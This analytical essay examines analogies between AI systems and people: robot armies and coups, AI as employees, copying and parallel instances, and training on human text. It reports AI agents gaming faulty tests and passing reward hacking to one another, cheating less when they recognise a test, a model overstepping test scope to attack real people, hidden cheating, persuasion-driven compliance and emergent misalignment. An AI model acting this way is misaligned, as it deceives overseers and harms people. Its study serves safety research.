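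An invented example shows how confident a listener has to be that robots would refuse. Suppose a head of state who attempts a coup succeeds 10 per cent of the time with human soldiers, 50 per cent with obedient robots and 2 per cent with robots that refuse. If the listener thinks it 70 per cent likely that the robots would refuse, the coup's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16 per cent. That is higher than with human soldiers, even though the robots would probably refuse. On these figures, replacing soldiers with robots lowers the risk only if the listener is more than 83 per cent confident that the robots would refuse.

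The argument is therefore reasonably strong for leaders who control how their forces are built. Human armies already contain people who will refuse some orders, whether or not the government wants them, but an AI army contains systems that will refuse only if somebody puts them there. The leader they might have to refuse may have a say in that decision.

### Employees who share our motives

Another argument of this kind is about whether AI systems will do what their owners want. Business owners struggle to get employees to act in the firm's interest. Staff waste time, hide mistakes and sometimes steal, even though they have a conscience and some fear of disgrace, and their employers, being human too, understand them fairly well. AI systems do not share human nature, so, the argument goes, their aims should be even harder to align with the firm's.

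The missing conscience does favour the conclusion, but shared human nature also causes much of the owner's problem. Employees want money, leisure and promotion for themselves, and they have families and lives outside the firm. An AI system has no family or living expenses. It may have acquired aims of its own in training, but that is the point in dispute, so it cannot serve as a premise. In terms of Horty's rule, one factor behind the old result may be absent from the new case.

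AI also differs from employees in a way that counts against the conclusion, because developers can inspect and retrain a model, which employers cannot do with a person's mind. An employer who left out money to test a clerk could do it once or twice before the clerk became suspicious. Developers can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations, record what happens inside the network, alter the weights and run the tests again. So the trouble with employees does not show that AI must be at least as troublesome.

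How much this helps depends on how well the tools work. Tests show only how a model behaves during testing, and researchers can so far interpret only part of what they record inside a network. Retraining can also produce the wrong behavior, as when OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with its grader during training.

The ability to retrain a model helps a developer who knows what to reward, but it also makes a missing conscience more dangerous when the developer is mistaken. For years, thousands of employees at the American bank Wells Fargo met their sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Others refused or complained, because their sense of right and wrong did not come from the bank and its targets did not remove it. A developer who rewards the wrong thing may meet no such resistance from a model, unless something in its earlier training provides it.

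An optimist can argue the opposite from the same source. Firms get a great deal of honest work out of people whose minds they cannot inspect or alter, so developers, who can do both with AI, should find it easier to manage. Like the pessimist's version, this argument counts only the differences that support it. It includes the developers' extra tools but ignores the fact that an AI doesn't have a human conscience.

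### Counting only the differences that help

The pessimist and the optimist each name a true difference whose effect on the conclusion is fairly clear, and each assumes, without saying so, that everything else is unchanged. In other debates about AI, people who find the comparison with animal breeding reassuring add that breeders could work only through genes, while gradient descent adjusts every weight. People who are alarmed by the comparison with coups add that AI can be copied. Either addition may be correct, but an audience that hears only one side's additions will think every difference supports that side.

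One way to check for this is to ask how each difference affects several conclusions, including some the speaker would rather avoid.

| How AI systems differ from people | Would it help a head of state seize power? | Would it help owners get AI to do what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can retrain them | Yes if he controls the training, no if it instils refusal | Yes, if the training rewards the right things |
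| They have no inborn conscience | Yes | No |
| They have no families or careers to protect | Unclear: he cannot threaten them, but they have less reason to fear a failed coup | Yes |
| Developers can examine them closely | No, if independent inspectors look for hidden loyalties | Yes, as far as the methods work |

The table makes it harder to use the coup argument and the employee argument together at full strength. Davidson and colleagues contrast human staff, whose allegiance a leader has to earn and keep, with an AI workforce that could be unwaveringly loyal. The employee argument is that such loyalty is harder to get from AI than from people. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, one person joked that it "Seems like alignment is working" if AI systems take over a country on someone's instructions and then hand the power back to that person.

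Both dangers can still be real, because nobody knows whether developers will manage to instil the loyalties they intend. But a listener who thinks it 80 per cent likely they will succeed should use that figure in both arguments. She should then worry a good deal about who gives the orders, and put the chance that AI systems are loyal to nobody at no more than 20 per cent.

The two dangers can also occur together. Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter might wrongly believe his AI systems were loyal to him, and his coup could succeed for a while until the systems took power for themselves. The same commenter thought an attempted coup would make this more likely, because a plotter who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it.

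## Copying, parallel instances and thinking speed

People often object to comparisons between AI systems and human workers by saying that AI can be copied. This can mean three things. A developer can duplicate a model's weights exactly, like any other computer file. A developer with enough chips can run many instances of those weights at once. And one instance may finish a chain of reasoning faster than a person could. None of these implies the others. For example, a firm could run a million instances that each reasoned more slowly than a clerk.

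### What limits each of them

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on one ordinary hard drive. Training a second surgeon, by contrast, takes as long as training the first. But the copy contains only what training put into the weights. Whatever an instance works out on the job stays in its working memory, the text it can refer to, and reaches other instances only if it writes it down and they read it. Unless developers train the weights further, a thousand instances are more like a thousand copies of an employee on her first day than of an experienced one.

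Chips limit how many instances can run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the bottleneck in chip production, to estimate how many processors can be built from the 2025 to 2027 supply. They then estimate how many continuously running agents each processor can support. In total, the processors could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents work through nights and weekends, those using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

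Hours are easier to estimate than workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5 could supply the equivalent of 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is so wide because the estimate depends on how one converts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, into human work. Comparing GPT-5's output with the speed of human thought gave 80 million workers. Comparing it with the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people an hour gave 2.4 million to 24 million. An instance also cannot yet fully replace an employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

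Individual instances already seem to be faster than people, though not enormously. Epoch AI puts human thinking at around 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part, at a cost in the millions of dollars. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached the proof after about 88 hours and used some 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each produced about 41 tokens a second, roughly five times the human rate. This is only a rough guide to speed, because a token of model output may be worth less than a token of human thought.

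Forecasts go much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario, projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

### Work that copies cannot divide

At 41 tokens a second, a single instance would have needed about a hundred years to write what OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours. Many instances can compress a century in this way only if much of the work can go on side by side. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on processors inspired, gives the limit. If *p* is the share of a task that people can divide and *N* is the number of instances, then

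speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *N*)

| Share of the work that divides | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1 million instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If 90 per cent of a ten-hour task can be divided among parallel instances, the remaining hour of work must still be done in sequence. So the task takes at least an hour, however many instances work on it.

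Serial speed, unlike copying, also shortens the indivisible hour. An instance that thinks five times as fast finishes the whole task in two hours, and a million such instances finish it in about twelve minutes. Steps that don't involve thinking limit the gain from serial speed. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thought makes the project at most ten times faster.

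*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents of different sizes and found that tasks made of independent parts gained most from extra agents, while highly serial tasks gained almost nothing. Even on the most divisible tasks, the gain was well below Amdahl's limit. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) attributes such losses partly to agents coordinating in ordinary language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. To account for the losses, it multiplies the number of agents, *N*, by an efficiency factor. With an efficiency of one half, ten agents speed up a task that is 90 per cent parallel by 3.6 times instead of 5.3.

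So someone who argues from a million copies can reasonably expect a large amount of separate work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law here, the principle that extra processors are best used to do more in the same time, not to finish a fixed problem sooner. But the claim that AI systems will outthink people before anybody can react is about a long chain of dependent steps, so it needs evidence about serial speed.

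Extra agents may also help less with harder problems. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that they mainly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems runs out very quickly. *AIRA_2* (2026) also assumes diminishing returns, modelling the performance of AI research agents with a score that depends on the logarithm of their number. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to count against this view, since a very large team of agents solved a famous open problem. But OpenAI describes the model it used as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the success came from the number of agents.

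### Wages and comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that a rival who is better at everything will leave people without work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still hire him, because typing takes time from her legal work. He has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that he gives up less by doing it. This argument depends on the lawyer's hours being scarce. If she could copy herself whenever there was typing to do, she would not need a secretary.

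Copying the weights does not remove this scarcity, because every instance uses chips that could be doing something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour on a set of chips yields $100 of research, and that the same chips can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in six minutes. Using them for bookkeeping gives up $10 of research, so a firm would pay a human bookkeeper up to $10 an hour. If chips then become so plentiful that their best remaining use yields $20 an hour, the most the firm would pay falls to $2. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage and can sell her work, but she can't live on what she earns. The difference is therefore critical to the claim that wages will hold up, but not to the claim that people and AI systems could gain from trade.

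Chips are currently scarce. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, although Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity is growing fast too. Li and Bye think a glut of agents, with too little work for them, is also possible. In any case, the ceiling on pay is low for tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10.

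Amdahl's law also suggests that copying could raise some wages. If agents can do nine-tenths of a job and a person must do the rest, adding many agents makes the person's tenth the bottleneck, and employers may compete for people who can do it. This effect would last only as long as agents could not do that tenth.

### What one bad employee can do

Firms survive dishonest employees partly because one person can do only so much. An embezzler has to sleep, works in one branch, and sits among colleagues with different temperaments, some of whom would report him. AI agents may not be limited in this way, because copies of the same model can work in parallel and could all go wrong together.

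Identical weights make this expectation doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Every run used the same weights, so there was no bad copy to dismiss. At that rate, if a firm put ten instances in the same situation, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one would go beyond its intended scope.

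Misconduct can also pass between agents as they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by hard-coding the wrong answer the test expected.

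Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

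Vaid tested how far one cheating agent's influence spreads in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked over five rounds and saw unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

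| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Team record with only honest work | 4% |
| Team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

These results weaken the comforting inference from human firms, but they don't justify assuming that every fault will spread. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating stood at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The influence of an accepted cheat also depended on memory. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's notes,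 the figure fell to 39 per cent.

Copying multiplies good conduct as well as bad. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. An employer could not count on 84 people to do the same. A workforce of copies therefore varies less than a human one, and its owner does very well or very badly depending on which model he chose. Copying strengthens a pessimist's argument only if he has some other reason to expect the model to be a bad one.

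### Punishment and reputation

Courts and employers also rely on offenders being around to be punished. A cashier who steals may lose her job, savings and reputation, and that risk helps keep her honest. An AI instance may finish its task and shut down minutes after misbehaving, and it has no savings or later career to lose. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but that affects every copy, including those that did nothing wrong.

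Whether this threat could deter an instance depends on what the model wants. A model that cares only about finishing its present task has no reason to fear that its weights will be withdrawn next month. A model that wants its weights to stay in use has much more to lose than an employee facing dismissal, but it also has a much stronger reason to hide what it did. Customers who hear that one instance deleted a company's files will also distrust all the others. This gives the developer a powerful reason to prevent such deletions, but it gives the instance one only if the instance cares about the developer's reputation.

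One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing deterrence. Some agents saw a line added after the accepted cheat, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the offender "was penalized". Copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. The line reported both the penalty and the cheat's failure, so either could have caused the fall. Vaid also cites earlier work in which researchers penalised models during training for reasoning openly about cheating. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating and concealed it in their reasoning.

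A forecaster who has rested several conclusions on the example of human employees should therefore expect copying to damage several of them together.

### Moral claims that grow with numbers

Much moral reasoning depends on counting people. An injury to a thousand people matters more than the same injury to one, and each adult has one vote in an election. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen to these practices if AI systems had well-being. They think that mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* lists two of the reasons. Such minds might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do, and they might outnumber people because developers can create them so quickly.

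Copying supports the idea that digital minds could be very numerous, but not the idea that any one of them could have a stronger claim than a human being. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper seems to conflate the two. A single mind with a much stronger claim than a human being could have priority for a scarce resource that only one of them can have. None of a million minds with ordinary claims would have that priority, but together they could outweigh a town when a government decides where to send electricity.

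The argument that pain matters wherever it occurs does not depend on how slowly people reproduce, so the ability to copy AI systems does not weaken it. Equal voting, by contrast, is fair partly because nobody can manufacture voters. If every instance had a vote, whoever owned the most chips could create a majority just before an election and shut it down afterwards. Copying is therefore a critical difference when extending equal voting to AI systems, but it is no reason to deny that they matter.

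None of this applies unless the instances are conscious. *Digital Minds* says it is uncertain whether the kinds of system that give rise to consciousness will have any commercial value, but warns that if there are incentives to build them, their population could explode very rapidly because they are easy to copy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an instance of some model is conscious, and 1.9 billion instances are running. The expected number of conscious instances, 19 million, is misleading because the instances are copies with the same weights and design, so very probably either all of them are conscious or none are.

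Counting instances may not be the right method. Philosophers have not settled whether two instances that perform exactly the same computation on the same input would be two subjects or one. An instance that thinks five times as fast as a person might also experience more in an hour than the person does.

### Running the same test again

Copying also lets testers repeat a test many times, which an employer cannot do with a clerk, and this is how AISI could measure a rate of nine in 43. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested the model in simulated replicas of the incident to find out why it had happened. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.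 Models from other companies gave similar results.

Developers can also compare copies. Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 relied on giving two copies of one model opposite beliefs about its grader. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its models broke into real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. If a new version of a model behaves worse than the last, the developer can restore the old weights exactly. This does not undo what the model's instances have already done or change copies that other people hold.

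Reassurance about a large deployment requires a very large number of repeated runs. By a standard statistical rule, 3,000 independent runs without a failure give about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If 100 million agents each faced the same situation once, a rate just below that limit would still produce nearly 100,000 failures.

The rule also assumes that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1's, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audits give similar evidence. *Anthropic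 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, internal signs of test recognition were linked to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how far, or in which direction, the recognition changed the choices.

Suppose a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent of the time when it doesn't, and suppose it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers will measure a cheating rate of about 12 per cent. Repeating the test ten thousand times will make that figure more precise but no closer to the 34 per cent that users would encounter. Testers can't just adjust every result upwards, because a model's belief that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had wrongly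 concluded that it was in a simulation.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. It also describes a typical safeguard, in which one frontier AI agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. If both are instances of the same model, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5 per cent of bad actions will together miss 0.25 per cent, but two copies that miss the same cases will still miss 5 per cent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. It notes that in some teams this number cannot rise above a fixed limit, however many agents join.

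Vaid's reviewer is an encouraging exception. It was an instance of gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents that cheated, but it approved only one of 172 cheats. Apparently a model can recognise misconduct when reviewing code even if it commits the same misconduct when trying to get its own code accepted. Using the same model as reviewer helps only with faults that don't also affect its judgement. For other faults, a model from another developer is a better reviewer, though models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes.

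## Whether training on human text justifies human psychological comparisons

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and many users take this as a reason to expect models to behave like people. Someone who gets a curt answer may guess that the model is annoyed. A tester may predict that a model will cut corners under a deadline because employees do. Critics reply that a model has no body, no childhood and no evolved drives, so human psychology is a poor guide to its behavior.

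The argument from human text relies on a common origin, which can be a better reason for a comparison than resemblance alone. The San are a better guide to old rock art in southern Africa than to European cave paintings because they share an origin with the people who made the African art. Language models may likewise have acquired some of the psychology of the people whose writing they were trained on. Learning to predict text is very different from inheritance, though, and the argument depends on how much of human psychology models acquire that way.

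### From human text to human behaviour

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent what produced it, including people's beliefs, aims and moods.
2. These representations survive post-training and shape what the finished assistant does.
3. Therefore regularities in human behaviour also appear in the assistant's behaviour.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates the first premise with a story completed by a base model, which has had only pre-training. In the opening, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David secretly wanted the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have done this without keeping track of what each of them knew and wanted.

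But a model can represent a state of mind without being in it, just as a crime writer can work out what a jealous husband would do next without being jealous. Writing is also a biased record of human life, because it covers dramatic events like murder far more often, relative to how often they happen, than routine ones like shopping for food. A model trained on it may therefore learn only roughly how people behave.

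There is direct evidence for the second premise. *Persona vectors* are patterns of activity in a network associated with a character trait, and adding one strengthens the trait. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors extracted early in pre-training still steer the same traits in the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode the emotional content of text as well as post-trained models do. Post-training still matters a great deal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil a desired character from the start of pre-training. After pre-training, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

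Training on human text supports comparing models to people for some psychological regularities and not others. Where it does, this is because the human regularity leaves a trace in writing, and the model reproduces it when it writes as a person or something like one. A difference between models and people is critical if it means that the regularity leaves no trace in writing, or that the model is no longer writing in that way.

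### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their version of this argument the persona selection model, and they credit several earlier writers with the idea. In pre-training, a model learns to portray a vast range of characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly deal with that character, while the network is more like its author. On this view, it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but it is as sensible to discuss the Assistant's goals as those of a character in a story.

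To predict the effects of rewarding a response, developers should therefore ask what sort of person would respond that way, because training will make the Assistant more like that person. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

The account explains some strange behaviour that nobody seems to have trained into the models. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Some of the resemblance to people is deliberate, though. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the paper, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational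 and to respond warmly.

Human text also describes AI characters. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a thought about keeping its secret goal hidden, it filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and others, who found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pre-training text produced a worse-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of good behaviour produced a better-behaved one. A forecaster who accepts the persona account therefore has to consider whether the model will draw on training text about people or about machines.

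### Choices, persuasion and changes of mind

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can predict individual human choices. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, meaning they trained it further, on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose choices it had not seen. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks and 56 per cent for the original Llama. These percentages are converted from the paper's log-likelihoods.

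Centaur also predicted choices in a familiar task with a new story, and in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. But Centaur learned directly from human choices, so the original Llama is the better test of what a model learns from general text. Llama nearly matched the specialised models without special training, although it could also infer a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript.

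Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that much of Centaur's success came from predicting habits in people's choices, such as whether they tend to repeat the last one. They took the four tasks on which it did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and it beat them on two when given only the sequence of choices. It did better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so the instructions did help. But a good part of its accuracy apparently came from such habits, and predicting them does not require a model of a person thinking about a task.

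Bowers and colleagues (2025) found cases in which Centaur behaved quite unlike a person. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can produce the same behaviour through entirely different mechanisms, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanisms of thought. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to explain the human mind, but someone who only wants to predict a language model needs to know where the two mechanisms lead to different results. They do so when repeating digits, because the human limit comes from the brain, while the network can access the whole list as it answers.

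Researchers have also found effects from social psychology in ordinary chatbots. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues reported that classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests it should refuse from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. They repeated the work with three newer models and 126,000 conversations in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), and compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent, according to PsyPost. These techniques affect models and people in similar ways, but perhaps for different reasons. Someone who has agreed to a small favour may grant a larger one to avoid seeming inconsistent, while a model may do so because speakers in its training text who start to help usually carry on.

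The same doubt arises about cognitive dissonance. People who write an essay against their own opinion tend to shift towards what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. The usual explanation is that acting against a belief is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its stated opinion of him then moved towards the position it had argued, and moved much further when the researchers gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. They add that nobody yet knows how faithfully this reflects the human mechanism.

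In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a different explanation of the human effect. He proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and that an observer learns more from free choices than from forced ones. A text predictor could produce GPT-4o's result in the same way without any discomfort, since somebody who chooses to praise Putin probably likes him.

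All these effects are famous, so the models' training data presumably includes descriptions of them. If the models learned the effects from accounts of experiments, they should show them most strongly when psychologists have written about them and most weakly when nobody has noticed them. A forecaster would learn most from the unnoticed effects.

### Emergent misalignment

The persona account has been most successful in explaining an effect that surprised its discoverers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As they expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It asserted that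 AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, 20 per cent of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. They call this emergent misalignment. They did not find it in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with the requests changed so that the user asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. They attribute it more to the assistant's apparent intent than to the code itself.

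Marks and colleagues' rule predicts this. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's software is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asked for the flaws, writing them shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. The same reasoning explains why telling a model during training that an exploit is allowed reduces the spread of reward hacking.

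Research on a network's internal activity gives human psychological comparisons some support. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had an open-weight model from Alibaba read identical text attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. By comparing the model's activity in the two cases, Nadaf found a small group of directions that encode what sort of person is speaking. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

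However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented more than the change of character. The experiment also cannot show that the directions came from human text, because the model had already been through post-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they found that a base model's activity in response to a question helped to predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning.

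The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. The 20 per cent that Betley and colleagues reported came from eight selected questions, and the figure was 6 per cent on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on secretly insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the version with a teaching purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. That is the reverse of what the persona account predicts, at least for a model of this size. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why such narrow training has such broad effects is still an open question.

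Even if the persona account of emergent misalignment is right, the effect is a reason not to treat a model as a person. A contractor who spends a month writing careless code does not start praising dictators. His memories, friends and habits keep his character stable, and people are often bad in one part of life and decent in the rest. Fictional characters are more consistent. A reader who sees a man kick a dog expects him to cheat his business partner. Fine-tuning on one kind of bad behavior seems to change a model in the way that the kick changes the reader's opinion of the man.

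Some changes do not fit even this comparison. Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment by training GPT-4o on lists of numbers from a model that they had told to be evil. The lists contained many numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, which could have hinted at a character. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which the researchers first removed 34 such numbers. Training could still pass on the misalignment, although a human reader could not infer a bad character from the remaining numbers. The effect depends on the two models having started from the same or closely matched weights, and nothing in human psychology corresponds to that.

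### Self-reports

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

People also misreport how their minds work. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. So a model's wrong explanation of its own behavior does not by itself make the model unlike a person.

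The gap between explanation and method is probably wider for a model than for a person. A person who says she carried the one usually did, because she learned to do it and to describe it together. A model learns to describe addition from text in which people explain it, but it learns to add by whatever steps predict the right digits. Pre-training does little to make the description match the steps, so the model's explanation is better evidence of how people say they add than of how the model adds.

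The same problem affects what models write about their feelings. When a person says she is in distress, the most likely explanation is usually that she is. A model trained on human writing would produce the same sentence in the same situation whether or not it felt anything, because that is what people in such situations write. Training on human text therefore makes the model's words easier to predict but weaker evidence of what, if anything, it feels. This is no reason to think that the model feels nothing.

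Marks and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, partly for a practical reason. Most people in the training text expect decent treatment and resent being denied it, so a model might portray an Assistant that bears a grudge and acts on it. This argument works even if the Assistant only behaves resentfully and feels no resentment.

### No body, no drives, no continuous life

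Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, complains that research on AI safety and AI welfare has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism". Natural selection acted on animals that each had one body, one point of view and a constant struggle to survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such history. He argues that they could be like us but don't have to be.

This is a good reply to the claim that any capable system must fear death because all animals do. It is weaker against the argument from text, because there the fear would come from reading about people who fear death. In the earlier formula, Drexler lowers *r* for the comparison with animals but leaves the text in the baseline. A model might resist being shut down because the characters it has learned to portray would. But its behaviour might then change when the situation suggests a different character,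 whereas a drowning person struggles regardless of what they have read.

Similarly, a model without a body can still write convincingly about hunger or claim to wear a blazer, but it lacks the causes of tiredness, ageing and pain. A supervisor who expects an agent to become careless at the end of a long shift is wrongly assuming that it gets tired. The agent may still become careless, perhaps because it has lost track of a very long conversation, but the timing and the remedy will be different.

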